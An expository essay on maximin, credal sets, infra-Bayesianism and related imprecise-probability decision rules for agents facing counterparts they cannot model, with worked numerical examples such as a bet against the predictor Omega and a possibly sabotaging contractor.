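# Worst-case and imprecise-probability decision rules for agents facing a more capable or adversarial counterpart

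## Why a prior fails against a counterpart the agent cannot model

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Under a worst-case rule, the agent instead finds the lowest value each option would yield over a range of possibilities, and chooses the option for which that value is highest. Imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that represents what somebody knows with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, can supply that range. Mathematical economists were using it well before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence.

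Worst-case and imprecise-probability rules interest AI safety researchers because an agent may have to deal with a counterpart it cannot fully model. The counterpart may be a person, a program or an adversary whose behaviour affects the agent's outcome, and the clearest case is one more capable than the agent. Maximising expected utility has good guarantees when the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers, but the truth about such a counterpart usually is not.

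### Agents, environments and priors

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) explains the basic terms using a bird and three levers. At each step, the bird takes an action (stepping on a lever) and receives an observation (some seeds or nothing). The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The environment is everything outside the agent, including any counterpart, and is represented by a function that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history. Utility is a number that measures how good a history is; for the bird, it might be a count of seeds that gives more weight to earlier ones. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the policy's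 expected utility.

The bird does not know how often each lever pays. Each candidate description of the environment is a hypothesis, and a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, chosen before seeing any evidence. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the bird gives weight 0.4 to "lever 1 always pays" and 0.6 to "lever 1 never pays". Before its first step, it acts as though lever 1 pays with probability 0.4. After one payout, the weight of the second hypothesis falls to 0.

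As in this example, even a prior over a thousand hypotheses averages out to a single environment with one probability for each observation. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for that averaged environment.

### What a grain of truth buys

The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show that no agent can begin by taking every environment seriously, so an agent has to start from a restricted class of hypotheses. A problem is realizable if the true environment belongs to this class. If the prior also gives the true environment some positive weight, however small, the prior has a grain of truth.

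In that case, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions implies that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of what it will observe under the policy it is following. This does not guarantee accurate predictions about other policies, so a bird that never tries lever 3 can be wrong about it forever.

If the prior gives the truth zero weight, it is misspecified and the theorem no longer applies. Gelb's companion piece, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates this with a forecaster who watches an endless series of coin flips. The forecaster assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Under those assumptions, the probability of heads on the next flip after *h* heads in *n* flips is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

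With a real biased coin, the forecast converges to the bias. With a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prior is misspecified, but the forecast settles at 1/2, the best any fixed bias can do. A third coin alternates in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Applying the rule at the end of each block gives the following results.

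| Flips so far | Heads so far | Outcome the forecaster favours | Its probability | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | heads | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | tails | 0.60 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | heads | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | tails | 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | heads | 0.67 | 32 tails |

Each time the sequence switches between heads and tails, the forecaster puts a probability of about two-thirds on the outcome that is about to stop appearing. In the block of 32 tails, the forecast takes eleven flips to return to even odds, and each period of error lasts about twice as long as the one before. The share of heads swings between roughly one-third and two-thirds forever, so there is no fixed bias for the forecast to converge to.

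Adding "blocks of doubling length" to the prior would fix this failure. But if someone lays the coin down by hand and can compute the forecaster's rule, they can always show the side the rule rates less likely. The forecast will then favor the wrong side whenever it favors either one. Enlarging the prior doesn't help, because that person can compute the enlarged rule too.

### Why the counterpart falls outside the hypotheses

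The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation to run than the agent itself. The agent therefore cannot hold an exact model of itself. It also cannot hold an exact model of something that models it, since a perfect model of its own predictor would contain a perfect model of the agent. Kosoy calls the Bayesian's position dogmatic because the agent gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world is computationally simple.

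Game theorists met the same difficulty much earlier, when they asked how two rational players could learn to predict each other. If each player tries to simulate the other, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each plays a best response to its beliefs and has a prior with a grain of truth. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

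It is easy to find small classes of strategies that preserve the grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until step *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever prior a player holds over this class, the best response is also in it. If tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best response is no longer in the class and the grain of truth is lost. Leike and colleagues remark that this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. When two agents are part of each other's environment, they cannot both meet that requirement.

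There are also impossibility theorems, such as Foster and Young's (2001), which is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium both play at random. But a player who maximises expected utility has a reason to randomise only if both sides are worth exactly the same, and if the payoffs are perturbed by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability zero. So neither player randomises. A player who had learned to predict the other would then exploit the prediction, so the two cannot both predict well and both act rationally on their beliefs.

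Some classes of strategies avoid this barrier. Leike and colleagues found a class containing every computable strategy along with the best responses to it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended the construction. Both rely on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when the program consults the device itself. The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random in borderline cases. Some such oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answers, though nobody running it can tell how close the current approximation is.

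The solution therefore exists in principle, but it assumes that all players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit they find hard to justify. They suggest that this assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but it suits an adversary rather badly. Even if its prior contains a grain of truth, a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to act well in a world where one wrong step does permanent damage, because it will avoid the experiments that would correct its prior.

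### The bet against Omega

Gelb uses a bet to examine what an agent with a misspecified prior loses against a cleverer counterpart. Two yes-no questions, A and B, each have the answer yes with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of them and offers the agent a bet on it. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows a great deal about the true answers and can predict what the agent will say.

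Bob is a Bayesian. His beliefs are a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes, as most people would, that what he says has no influence on what is true. When Omega asks question A, Bob has some probability *p* that the answer is yes. Either *p* or 1 − *p* is at least 1/2, so he expects to make at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 on one side of the bet, and he takes it. This holds for any joint distribution, including one in which he suspects that Omega's choice of question carries a hint about the answer, because he updates on the hint before betting.

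If Bob plans to answer yes to both questions, he is right about both with probability 1/4. In the other three-quarters of cases, Omega asks a question he would get wrong.

| True answers (A, B) | Probability | Omega asks | Bob, saying yes, gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1/4 | either | +1.10 |
| yes, no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| no, yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| no, no | 1/4 | either | −1 |

Bob's true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.275 − 0.75 = −$0.475 a round. Any other fixed pair of answers rearranges the rows but gives the same expected loss. Gelb calls the arrangement a Dutch book, the traditional name for a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Bob wins a quarter of the time, so he may not lose in a single round, but over many rounds an overall loss becomes almost certain.

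Ingrid, the other player in Gelb's example, declines to assign a probability to Omega's choice. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. It is represented by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45".

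The worst-case value of a policy, also called its lower expectation, is the lowest expected utility that the policy has under any distribution in the credal set. For a credal set *C* and a policy π,

worst-case value of π = min over *P* in *C* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[utility of π].

Maximin is the rule that chooses the policy for which this number is highest.

Ingrid's credal set contains every joint distribution of the kind Bob considered, in which the answers are uniform over the four combinations and Omega's choice may depend on them in any way. The distribution in the table is one member. If she plans to say yes to both questions, her worst-case value is −0.475, which occurs under that member. Each of the other three ways of answering both questions has the same worst-case value, under a different member. If she bets on A alone and declines B, the worst member is the one in which Omega asks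 A exactly when she would get it wrong, and the value is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.50. Declining both questions yields 0 under every member. This is the only one of her nine deterministic policies whose worst-case value is not negative, so Ingrid declines both.

Averaging over the credal set would not help Ingrid, because it would put her back in Bob's position in the bet. Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't take a mixture of all the distributions and carry on as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered with the example of a string of bits. Someone may believe that every odd-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the even-numbered ones, which might even follow a pattern that no computer could generate. A credal set can represent that belief as it stands, but averaging over the set produces a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the even-numbered bits.

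Ingrid's refusal depends on her having no private source of randomness. If she could toss a coin that Omega cannot foresee and answer accordingly, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and her worst-case value would be +$0.05. Bob could toss a coin too, but he never sees a positive reason to, because by his own estimate a random answer is worth no more than the better of the two definite ones. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Kosoy (2020) treat the random-number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased or the counterpart may be able to inspect it. Under that assumption, declining is the best Ingrid can do.

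### The Bayesian reply and its price

A Bayesian can reply that Bob's prior should have accounted for his counterpart. If Bob believes that whatever he says will turn out wrong three times in four, he expects to lose $0.475 by betting, so he declines and does exactly as well as Ingrid. If he only gives this hypothesis some weight at the outset, a run of losses will raise that weight until he stops betting. Such a prior is mathematically valid. The bet therefore counts against Bayesians who make ordinary assumptions about cause and effect, but it does not show that every Bayesian must lose.

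The drawback, according to Gelb, is an odd causal structure. The answer to question A is settled by the time Omega asks it, yet Bob must believe that the answer is probably no if he says yes and probably yes if he says no. He could instead believe that his answer changes nothing, and that Omega foresaw it and chose the question accordingly. That is more sensible, but it means the world responds to Bob's policy as well as his actions, which the definition of an environment given above does not allow. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has foreseen the agent's choice.

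I think the more serious cost is that Bob needs the right suspicion in advance.

A different counterpart would call for a different hypothesis, and a prior that covers all these hypotheses runs into the limits on modelling described earlier. Ingrid needs no theory of how Omega picks its questions, but she would still decline to bet if Omega chose by tossing a coin, and so would forgo the five cents a round that betting would then earn.

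### Does learning require simulation?

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether an agent that cannot simulate its counterpart is therefore unable to learn about it. Suppose a function assigns a whole number to each graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). The learner's two hypotheses are that this number is the size of the largest clique (the largest group of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (the largest group with no two points joined). No known method computes either quantity efficiently for large graphs, but a learner who can choose which graphs to ask about needs only one query. In a graph of *n* points with every pair joined, the largest clique has size *n* and the largest independent set has size 1, so the reply identifies the true hypothesis. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis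 class as a whole, not on how hard its individual members are to compute.

Kosoy granted the example but denied that it matters much, because outside contrived cases a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A Bayesian would need a class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions, though no theorem supports this judgement. The example also has a weakness, because a learner who knows that the rule is "largest clique" still cannot work out the number for a large new graph, and an agent who has to act needs to know what the counterpart will do next.

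### Where infra-Bayesianism came from

Infra-Bayesianism is the most developed attempt in alignment theory to build a full account of learning and decision-making on Ingrid's way of reasoning. Its hypotheses are credal sets, or generalisations of them, and the agent evaluates its policies by maximin. An infra-Bayesian agent can still hold a prior, but over credal sets. The hope is that one of these sets captures some true and useful property of the world while leaving the rest of the world undescribed.

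Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published the theory in August 2020 after about five months of joint work. It grew out of Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models", which concerned predicting sequences with hypotheses that describe only part of them. Appel had meant to write up those posts in one short piece, but the mathematics did not work as it stood. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the project grew. By their own account, almost all of the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote the text.

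Infra-Bayesianism uses the sets of distributions from imprecise probability. It adds a link to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and learns over time, and a more general kind of set that allows consistent updating. Whatever picks the worst member of the set is nicknamed "Murphy". The guarantees are lower bounds, so an agent whose world is not adversarial will do better than its worst-case value. Regret, the agent's shortfall from a stated benchmark, is used to measure how quickly it can learn.

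This work was part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove mathematical statements about how an AI system will behave in an unknown environment. Existing theory offered little help when the prior was misspecified. Even for an agent that only observes, the best result Diffractor and Kosoy could find required the environment to be ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy regards that requirement as unrealistic because the interesting things happen before the environment settles.

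The original posts are difficult, and a note later added at the top directs newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which starts with credal sets and builds up to the general theory. Recent research on the framework includes *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

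## Describing the counterpart by a set of possibilities

The puzzle determines Ingrid's credal set, because Gelb's bet fixes the odds of the two answers and leaves Omega's choice of question open. Outside a puzzle, an agent's designer has to choose which distributions to include. This choice determines much of what the agent does, since maximin judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst.

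Suppose an agent can hire an outside contractor, a program whose workings it cannot inspect, to do a job. The job comes back on time (utility 10), late (utility 4) or sabotaged (utility −20), and not hiring has utility 0. The designer's best guess at the three probabilities is 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so hiring has an expected utility of 7 + 1 − 1 = 7. If the designer uses a set of probabilities around this guess instead, the worst-case expected utility of hiring depends on which probabilities the set includes.

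### Bounds and neighbourhoods

The simplest description puts bounds on probabilities. The set contains every distribution *P* with *l*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x*) for each outcome *x*. The worst distribution in the set is found by giving every outcome its lower bound, then adding the remaining probability to the worst outcome up to its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on until none is left. For example, suppose the designer puts "on time" between 0.6 and 0.8, "late" between 0.15 and 0.35, and "sabotaged" between 0 and 0.1. The lower bounds add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, 0.1 goes to "sabotaged" and 0.15 to "late". The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiring has a worst-case value of 6 + 1.2 − 2 = 5.2.

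Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "blue or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3. A designer therefore has to value a policy using the single distribution that is worst for the policy as a whole, rather than adding up the worst case for each outcome separately.

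A neighbourhood starts from the best guess *P*<sub>0</sub> and admits every distribution close to it. Closeness needs a measure, and a common one is total variation, which gives the set

{*P* : |*P*(*A*) − *P*<sub>0</sub>(*A*)| ≤ *e* for every event *A*}.

The worst distribution in the set shifts probability *e* from the best outcomes to the worst one. With *e* = 0.1, the contractor's probabilities become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and hiring is worth 4.

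Neighbourhoods suit an agent that trains in a simulator and then works in a slightly different world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that this requires a simulation accurate enough to serve as the centre. When the counterpart is more capable than the agent, the designer has less reason to trust that centre than any other part of the description.

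### Contamination

Under contamination, a model that dates back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, the best guess holds with weight 1 − *e*, and with weight *e* anything may happen. The set is

{(1 − *e*)*P*<sub>0</sub> + *eQ* : *Q* any distribution}.

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the same set in terms of bounds: each outcome keeps at least 1 − *e* times its original probability, and there are no separate upper bounds. The worst choice of *Q* puts all its probability on the worst outcome, so

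worst-case value = (1 − *e*) × expected utility + *e* × minimum utility.

For the contractor with *e* = 0.1, contamination gives 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3. Total variation gives a slightly lower value because its worst distribution takes all 0.1 of the probability from the best outcome, whereas contamination takes it from all three outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

| Description of the contractor | Worst member (on time, late, sabotaged) | Value of hiring |
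|---|---|---|
| Best guess alone | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 7.0 |
| Bounds on each outcome | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 5.2 |
| Contamination, *e* = 0.1 | 0.63, 0.225, 0.145 | 4.3 |
| Total variation, *e* = 0.1 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 4.0 |
| No constraint | 0, 0, 1 | −20.0 |

When the possible damage is large, small changes in *e* can reverse the decision. Suppose a policy has expected utility 10 and minimum utility −1000, and refusing has utility 0. With *e* = 0.001, the policy's worst-case value is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so the agent acts. With *e* = 0.01, it is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the agent refuses. The two options have equal value at *e* = 10/1010, or about 0.0099. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that *e* is usually interpreted as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. Few designers could say whether that probability is one in a thousand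 or one in a hundred for a counterpart they do not understand.

The worst outcome matters as much as *e*. If it were −1,000,000, refusing would have the higher worst-case value once *e* exceeded about one in 100,000, and if utility has no lower limit, every *e* above zero gives a worst-case value of minus infinity. Chen and colleagues avoid this by learning from data a bounded region that contains most of the probability, confining the contamination to that region, and bounding the tail's contribution separately. Their method works for house prices and heavy-tailed demand. An adversary is a harder case because it may be able to cause something worse than anything in the region, which was learned from data collected before it had done so.

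### Fixing some facts and leaving the rest open

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model assigns to each action *a* a convex set *M*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent may observe next, without requiring a central distribution. The designer uses what they know to shape *M*(*a*), and the counterpart may pick any distribution in it. When the agent faces this choice of action repeatedly, the problem is called a robust bandit.

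A household robot can describe its own movements and the behaviour of objects with ordinary probabilities, but it can describe people only with a set of possibilities, partly because people may respond to what the robot did earlier. A self-driving car can predict traffic in part from physics and common habits, but it cannot put fixed probabilities on the quirks of individual drivers or on unknown objects that come within range of its sensors. An AI system that manages a portfolio faces price movements that nobody can forecast and traders who study its past behaviour to profit from it.

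Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a person, and its grip holds with probability 0.9 whatever the person does. If the grip holds, going now earns 1 when the person steps aside and 0.3 when the person blocks the way. Waiting for the person to leave earns 0.6 because of the delay. A dropped box earns 0. The model gives a probability for the grip holding but none for what the person does. In the worst case the person blocks the way, so going now has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Waiting has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so a robot that follows the worst-case rule waits.

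An environment is consistent with a model if, after every history, the distribution that follows each action belongs to that action's set. The person may step aside a hundred times and then start blocking because of something the robot did, and the model remains true. Several models can be true at once. If the person blocks the way with probability at most 0.2 after any history, a tighter model that includes this bound is also true, and it raises the worst-case value of going now to 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.774, so the robot should go.

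When the agent cannot model its counterpart, a set of possibilities is easier for the designer to specify than the other forms of description. The designer has to know what the counterpart cannot change, such as the reliability of the grip, but does not have to estimate what the counterpart is likely to do.

### Reading missing probability as ignorance

A set can also come from a prior built for another purpose. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, uses a prior that mixes the predictions of a vast class of programs and gives simpler programs more weight. Some of these programs stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies.

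Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The prior then stands for a credal set: all the distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the prior does. They evaluate policies over this set with a Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility *u* is

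∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*,

where ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the probability that the prior guarantees to outcomes worth at least *b*.

Suppose the possible outcomes have utilities of 10, 4 and 1, and the prior gives 0.5 to the best and 0.3 to the middle one, leaving 0.2 unassigned. A utility of at least 1 is certain, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1 × 1 = 1. The levels from 1 to 4 contribute 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the levels from 4 to 10 contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3, for a total of 6.4. Assigning the missing 0.2 to the worst outcome gives the same total, 5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 6.4. For sets of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the worst-case value. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) explains this agreement with a general method that puts weights on groups of outcomes, takes the extreme value within each group, and averages those values using the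 weights. Contamination is the special case in which weight *e* goes on the group of all outcomes.

If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is always possible, death and ignorance give the same value, because the worst continuation, like death, gives no further reward. The values differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step *t* has weight 2<sup>−*t*</sup>, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end is treated as death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. If the end is treated as ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent chooses action 2.

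Negative rewards have the opposite effect. If missing probability is treated as a chance of death, an agent that expects only losses gains by dying, since death stops them. If it is treated as ignorance, the agent has no such motive, because the worst continuation is more losses. Wyeth and Hutter also find that the ignorance value has better computability properties, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate it from below. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism and that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 might be easier to defend. Another difficulty for an agent facing an adversary is that the size of the set of possibilities depends on how many programs stop producing output, which has no evident connection with how dangerous the counterpart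 is.

### Too narrow and too wide

A set that is too narrow omits the real counterpart. Suppose the contractor's true probabilities are 0.35 for on-time delivery, 0.25 for late delivery and 0.4 for sabotage. The expected value of hiring it is then 3.5 + 1 − 8 = −3.5. An agent using the total-variation set of radius 0.1 calculates a worst-case expected value of 4 and hires it. The calculation cannot reveal the error, because it considers only distributions in the set. A long run of bad jobs would eventually reveal it by being improbable under every distribution in the set, but a contractor that behaves well until an important job arrives produces no such run.

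A set that is too wide fails more visibly. With no constraint, hiring any contractor who could sabotage the job is worth −20, even one with a spotless record or better terms. The rule then gives no way to choose among the active policies, and it recommends refusing them all if refusing has a guaranteed value. A sign of this failure is that clearly different policies share the same very low worst-case value. When all the active policies have the same minimum, contamination with *e* below 1 breaks the tie by ranking them by expected utility under the best guess.

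A set of probabilities that is too wide can also prevent learning. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard argues against the view that someone with no evidence about a proposition should have a belief that covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, partly because this rules out inductive learning in certain cases. Suppose the evidence favours "honest" over "dishonest" by 1000 to 1. A member of the set that starts with a probability of 0.0001 for "honest" ends at about 0.09, and members that start lower end lower. If the set contains every starting probability above 0, the lower bound stays at 0 however much evidence arrives.

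### Who sets the size, and on what evidence

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, observes that most people would reject arbitrarily precise beliefs about many real questions, and that once they grant this, the remaining dispute is over how much imprecision a given case calls for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Isaac Levi held that someone may leave a probability open because they clearly judge that the evidence does not warrant any number, rather than because they are confused or introspect poorly. Levi also separated what a person is uncertain about from what they take for granted. Someone drawing marbles from an urn normally assumes that the draws are independent and that nobody is deceiving them, and these assumptions stay outside the model. Against a capable counterpart, these assumptions are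 the most likely reason for a set of possibilities to be too narrow.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made "imprecise probability" the standard term, distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but is unknown from cases where the probability itself is indeterminate. More data can narrow the range for a sabotage rate that is fixed but unknown, but there may be no stable rate to estimate if the contractor decides afresh each time.

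Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) lists alongside contamination as a way to build credal sets, illustrates the difference. After *n* observations, of which *k* had a certain outcome, it puts the probability of that outcome between *k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), where *s* is a caution constant, often 1 or 2. This amounts to contaminating the observed frequencies with *e* = *s*/(*n* + *s*). For the earlier policy, worth 10 if all goes well and −1000 at worst, setting *s* = 2 gives *e* = 2/202 after 200 clean jobs, which is exactly the level at which acting and refusing tie. The agent hires once it has seen 201 clean jobs, so a contractor that knows the formula can do 201 honest jobs and sabotage the next.

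When the data come from several sources, their disagreement is also evidence about how wide the set should be. In an example from *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), estimates of one outcome's probability from four training samples range from 0.1 to 0.4, and contaminating each estimate widens the range to between 0.09 and 0.58. But four samples collected while a counterpart was on its best behaviour would agree closely and produce a narrow set.

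Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that a decision maker should rate each distribution for reliability and keep those above a threshold that depends on the circumstances. They said little about how to measure reliability. A designer can instead drop the threshold and give every distribution a penalty based on how badly it conflicts with what is known. A credal set is the special case where the penalty is zero for distributions in the set and infinite for all others. Graded penalties remove the sharp cutoff, but the designer has to justify the penalty for each distribution.

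The counterpart's motives can also guide how wide to make the set. *Imprecise Probability I* compares the gap between lower and upper probability to a dealer's bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which the dealer will buy and sell, and treats the gap as a measure of how adversarial the other side is. On this view, the designer should widen the set when the other party knows more and stands to gain from the agent's mistakes, though this doesn't determine how much wider it should be.

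Evidence about what the contractor can do is more reliable than evidence about what it has done. If a backup that it cannot tamper with limits the loss from a betrayal to 20 instead of 1000, the value of *e* above which refusing is better rises from about 0.0099 to one-third. Under Walley's model with *s* = 2, five clean jobs would then be enough to justify hiring, and a betrayal on the sixth would lose 20.

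## Choosing the decision rule

Once the designer has chosen a credal set, the agent still needs a decision rule, and maximin is only one of several. The rules are easiest to compare on a single decision. A stranger, who may be honest or hostile, makes the agent an offer. The agent can accept it, accept it with a check that uses some resources but limits the damage, or decline.

| Option | If honest | If hostile | Greatest regret |
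|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Accept with a check | 7 | −5 | 5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Choosing without probabilities

If the agent knows nothing about how likely hostility is, its set contains every probability distribution over the two cases, and the worst-case value of an option is its lowest payoff. These values are −100 for accepting, −5 for checking and 0 for declining, so a maximin agent declines. It would still decline if an honest stranger's offer were worth a million and the check reduced the possible loss to a cent.

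Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, takes missed gains into account. An option's regret in a given case is the best payoff available in that case minus the option's own payoff. If the stranger is honest, the best payoff is 10, so checking has a regret of 3 and declining a regret of 10. If the stranger is hostile, the best payoff is 0, so accepting has a regret of 100 and checking a regret of 5. The agent picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is accepting with a check.

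Under this rule, the ranking of two options can depend on a third that the agent never takes. Suppose the agent can also report the stranger to the police, which pays 20 if the stranger is hostile and −25 if not. The best payoff against a hostile stranger is now 20, so the greatest regret rises to 25 for checking and 20 for declining, and is 35 for reporting. The agent now declines instead of checking, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. A counterpart that can add options could therefore change the agent's choice, even with options it doesn't expect the agent to take. Maximin does not have this weakness, because an option's lowest payoff does not depend on the other options.

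The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. His rule scores each option as

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. At α = 0 the rule is maximin. For the stranger's offer, the agent declines if α is below 5/12, checks if it is between 5/12 and about 0.969, and accepts if it is higher. All three options do at least as well with an honest stranger as with a hostile one, so here the rule gives the same answers as a prior that puts the probability of hostility at 1 − α. The designer has avoided stating a probability only by stating a degree of optimism, which is no easier to justify.

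### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose now that the agent's evidence puts the probability of hostility, *h*, between 0.01 and 0.3. The expected utility is 10 − 110*h* for accepting and 7 − 12*h* for checking.

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Greatest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −23 | 8.9 | 26.4 |
| Accept with a check | 3.4 | 6.88 | 2.02 |
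| Decline | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |

Maximin and minimax regret over this set both recommend the check. A Hurwicz agent, which gives weight α to the highest expected utility and 1 − α to the lowest, accepts only if α is above about 0.93.

A Bayesian with a single prior accepts if *h* is below 3/98 (about 0.031), checks if it is between that and 7/12 (about 0.583), and declines if it is higher. Raising the best guess from 0.02 to 0.05 therefore changes the Bayesian's decision from accepting to checking. The maximin agent checks whenever the upper end of its range for *h* is between 0.031 and 0.583, so a rough upper bound is enough.

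### Rules that permit several options

Other rules eliminate some options but may leave more than one. E-admissibility keeps every option that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality drops an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. For the stranger's offer, both rules leave accepting and checking as options but drop declining, because checking is better than declining at every value of *h* in the range.

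In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) uses six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7 to show how the rules differ.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain | E-admissible? | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | yes | yes |
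| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | no | no |

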